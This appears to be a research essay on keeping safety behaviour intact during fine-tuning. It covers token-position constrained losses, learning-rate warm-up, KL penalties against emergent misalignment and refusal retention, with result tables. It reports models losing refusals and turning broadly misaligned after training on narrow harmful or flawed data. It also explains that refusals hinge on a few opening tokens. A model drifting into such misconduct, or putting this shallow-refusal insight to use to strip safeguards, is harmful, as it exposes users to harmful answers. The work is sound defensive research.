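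Fine-tuning on harmless data can disturb those tokens. Chat models assign high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while most task datasets start directly with the answer. The model therefore assigns low probability to the first token of a training answer, and SFT makes its largest updates on unlikely tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disrupt the openings of refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates, and had reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

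### A limit for each token position

Their remedy compares the current model with the frozen base model, here the chat model with its safety training. If $r_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the ratio for the demonstrated token at position $t$, the loss is

$$\ell_t=-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\log r_t),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, and the base model is constant during differentiation, so

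$$-\nabla_\theta\ell_t=2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\log r_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

This is SFT with a weight of $2/(1+r_t^{\beta_t})$. The weight is 1 when the ratio is 1 and falls smoothly as the token becomes more likely than it was in the base model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

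| Ratio | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ | Weight, $\beta=0.5$ | Weight, $\beta=2$ | PSFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 |

When a demonstrated token has become less likely, PSFT corrects it more weakly than SFT would, while the smooth constraint corrects it more strongly. The smooth constraint always measures drift from the base model, whereas PSFT measures it from a reference that changes during training. Under the smooth constraint with plain gradient steps, raising a rare token's probability a hundredfold takes about 540 times as much training as under SFT when $\beta=2$, but only 1.1 times as much when $\beta=0.1$.

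The weight is always positive, so a token that appears in every demonstration would eventually approach probability 1. If the demonstrations vary, training settles between the base model's probabilities and the data's proportions. For example, if the base model gives three tokens probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the data contain them in proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), SFT reproduces the data's proportions, while the constrained loss with $\beta=2$ settles at about (0.61, 0.25, 0.14).

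Holding every token close to a fixed reference limits learning. In the PSFT ablation with a frozen old policy, the model learned little mathematics, although Zhu and colleagues measured a 2.5-point gain on IFEval. Varying $\beta_t$ by position avoids this by restricting five tokens tightly and leaving the rest almost free.

### How much of the protection comes from the warm-up?

The constraint has no effect on the first update, when every ratio is 1. Qi, Panda and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. They also tried this warm-up with ordinary SFT. The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers after training on three harmless datasets, with its score on the new task in brackets, all in per cent.

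| Training | Summaries | Database queries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 (25.5) | 1.5 (14.9) | 1.5 (25.5) |
| SFT | 23.4 (51.7) | 15.4 (99.1) | 3.3 (41.7) |
| SFT with warm-up | 3.8 (51.9) | 3.3 (99.1) | 2.9 (41.6) |
| Constrained SFT with warm-up | 3.2 (50.1) | 3.2 (98.5) | 2.0 (37.4) |

On harmless data, the warm-up alone gave nearly all the protection without lowering performance on the new task. Adding the constraint improved safety by at most another 0.9 points and lowered the mathematics score by 4.2 points. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, which was trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, hardly needed the warm-up or the constraint, since ordinary SFT raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

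Deliberately harmful data gave a different result. After training on one such dataset, Llama answered harmfully 88.9% of the time with SFT, 89.4% with SFT and a warm-up, 29.1% with the constraint alone, and 4.6% with the constraint and a warm-up. The paper's claim that most of the improvement comes from the objective therefore holds for harmful data but not for harmless data. These rates count only answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst of five ratings, so they exclude milder lapses.

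The position of the constraint also mattered. With $\beta=0.1$ at every position, the rate after training on the same harmful data was 86.2%. With $\beta=2$ at every position, it was 0.5%, but training on school mathematics under that setting left the model with a score of 2.1%, far below its score before training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by identity instead of position. It constrains the model's confidence in the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most between a safety-trained model and its pretrained version.

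Another approach is to make the safety training more robust before anyone fine-tunes the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. After ordinary SFT on summaries, the rate of harmful answers was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without this training. Fine-tuning on the harmful dataset still raised the rate to 55.2%.

### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

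Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that a model learns from narrow bad data. Betley et al. (2025) reported that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, then asked it general questions. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent.

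With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 18.8% to 1.6%, averaged over the four datasets, and incoherent answers fell from 18.1% to 1.3%. The model also learned less from the training data, with misaligned answers within the training domain falling from 35.7% to 19.2%. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback. Although bad medical advice isn't useful in itself, the drop shows how much the penalty interferes with learning in general. The strength of the penalty controls the trade-off, as these percentages of misaligned answers show.

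| $\lambda$ | Medical data: general questions | Medical data: medical questions | Code data: general questions | Code data: coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 52.5 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 0.5 | 50.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

Setting $\lambda=0.03$ removed most of the broad misconduct with almost no downside on the code data, but no setting achieved both on the medical data. Each result comes from a single run, though Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed the same pattern at $\lambda=0.1$.

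The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied even more. In one task, arithmetic symbols swapped meanings, so that a plus sign could mean multiplication. SFT reached 30% to 38% on the three versions with swapped symbols, while the model with the penalty scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. On questions in Faroese, which the model could not answer before training, the penalty helped slightly, raising the score from 41.6% with SFT to 44.6%. In RL on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty, to 87.7% with $\lambda=0.1$ and to 78.3% with $\lambda=0.3$.

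The total failure on swapped symbols is surprising. If the original model is the first argument of the divergence, every demonstrated token still has a high target probability under a penalty this weak, which should be enough for the model to learn the new rules. The penalty may have slowed learning so much that training ended before the model learned them.

The effect also depends on what the penalty measures. A penalty on changes in the model's internal activations, at the strengths tested, left broad misconduct at 18.8%. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results without limiting drift, by mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data. They chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This cut broad misconduct by 94% on the 7B model and left learning within the domain intact, though at 5% it was less effective on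 the 32B model. They also cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and co-workers that, after training with a KL penalty, a little further training without it brings the misconduct back.

Stopping training early may sometimes be enough. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task. With medical data, early stopping avoided a broader slide into untruthfulness in 67% of cases. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested different learning schedules but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two findings are compatible if early stopping works because the model fits the data slightly less well. They suggest that a method that only slows training, as PSFT's clip does, may not help once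 the model fits bad data equally well.

### Refusals in the retention study

Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation (SDFT) and measured retention in nine categories, two of which test safety. WildJailbreak uses prompts designed to get around safety training, and WildGuardTest measures refusal of harmful prompts. Both scores are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Training | WildJailbreak, 7B | WildGuardTest, 7B | WildJailbreak, 14B | WildGuardTest, 14B |
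|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 77.2 | 32.8 | 79.8 |
| Chemistry, SFT | 18.0 | 75.1 | 24.9 | 77.9 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 13.4 | 73.0 | 19.0 | 75.5 |
| Tool use, SFT | 17.6 | 73.8 | 26.6 | 78.2 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 15.8 | 74.3 | 23.2 | 77.6 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 10.7 | 65.2 | 15.2 | 73.5 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 11.8 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 74.8 |

Every fine-tuned model scored lower on both tests, although none of the training data concerned safety. These losses are hard to see in the average over nine categories. After SFT on chemistry, the 14B model lost 1.3 points on average but 7.9 points on WildJailbreak, a quarter of its original score. Under the study's rule for choosing settings, one extra point on the target can offset a nine-point loss in a single category. A developer who cares about refusals would need to give them more weight or set a separate limit on their decline.

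Training on the model's own answers (SDFT) didn't reliably protect refusals either. At both sizes, SDFT was safer than SFT after training on the bar exam but less safe after training on chemistry.

### What staying close preserves

A limit on drift can preserve only the safety the reference model already has. The 7B model scored a poor 21.5 on WildJailbreak before any fine-tuning, and preventing all drift would have kept it there. Limiting drift also makes unsafe behavior harder to fix. Suppose a model begins its answer to a certain harmful request with a compliant token 30% of the time, and a developer fine-tunes it to refuse. A KL penalty with $\lambda=1$ and the original model as the first argument keeps at least half of every token's original probability, so the compliant token would still have a probability of at least 15%. Likewise, protecting the first five tokens of an answer preserves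 a safeguard that acts on only the first few tokens.

It is unknown whether PSFT protects refusals, because none of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues list tests responses to harmful requests. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing honesty, and the chat benchmarks measure only which answers a judge prefers. At its published learning rate, PSFT would probably do little damage when trained on harmless data, but the warm-up results suggest that ordinary SFT with equally small first steps might do equally little. On harmful data, PSFT's moving reference is a weakness, because the clip would slow the rise in the probability of a compliant opening but not stop it.
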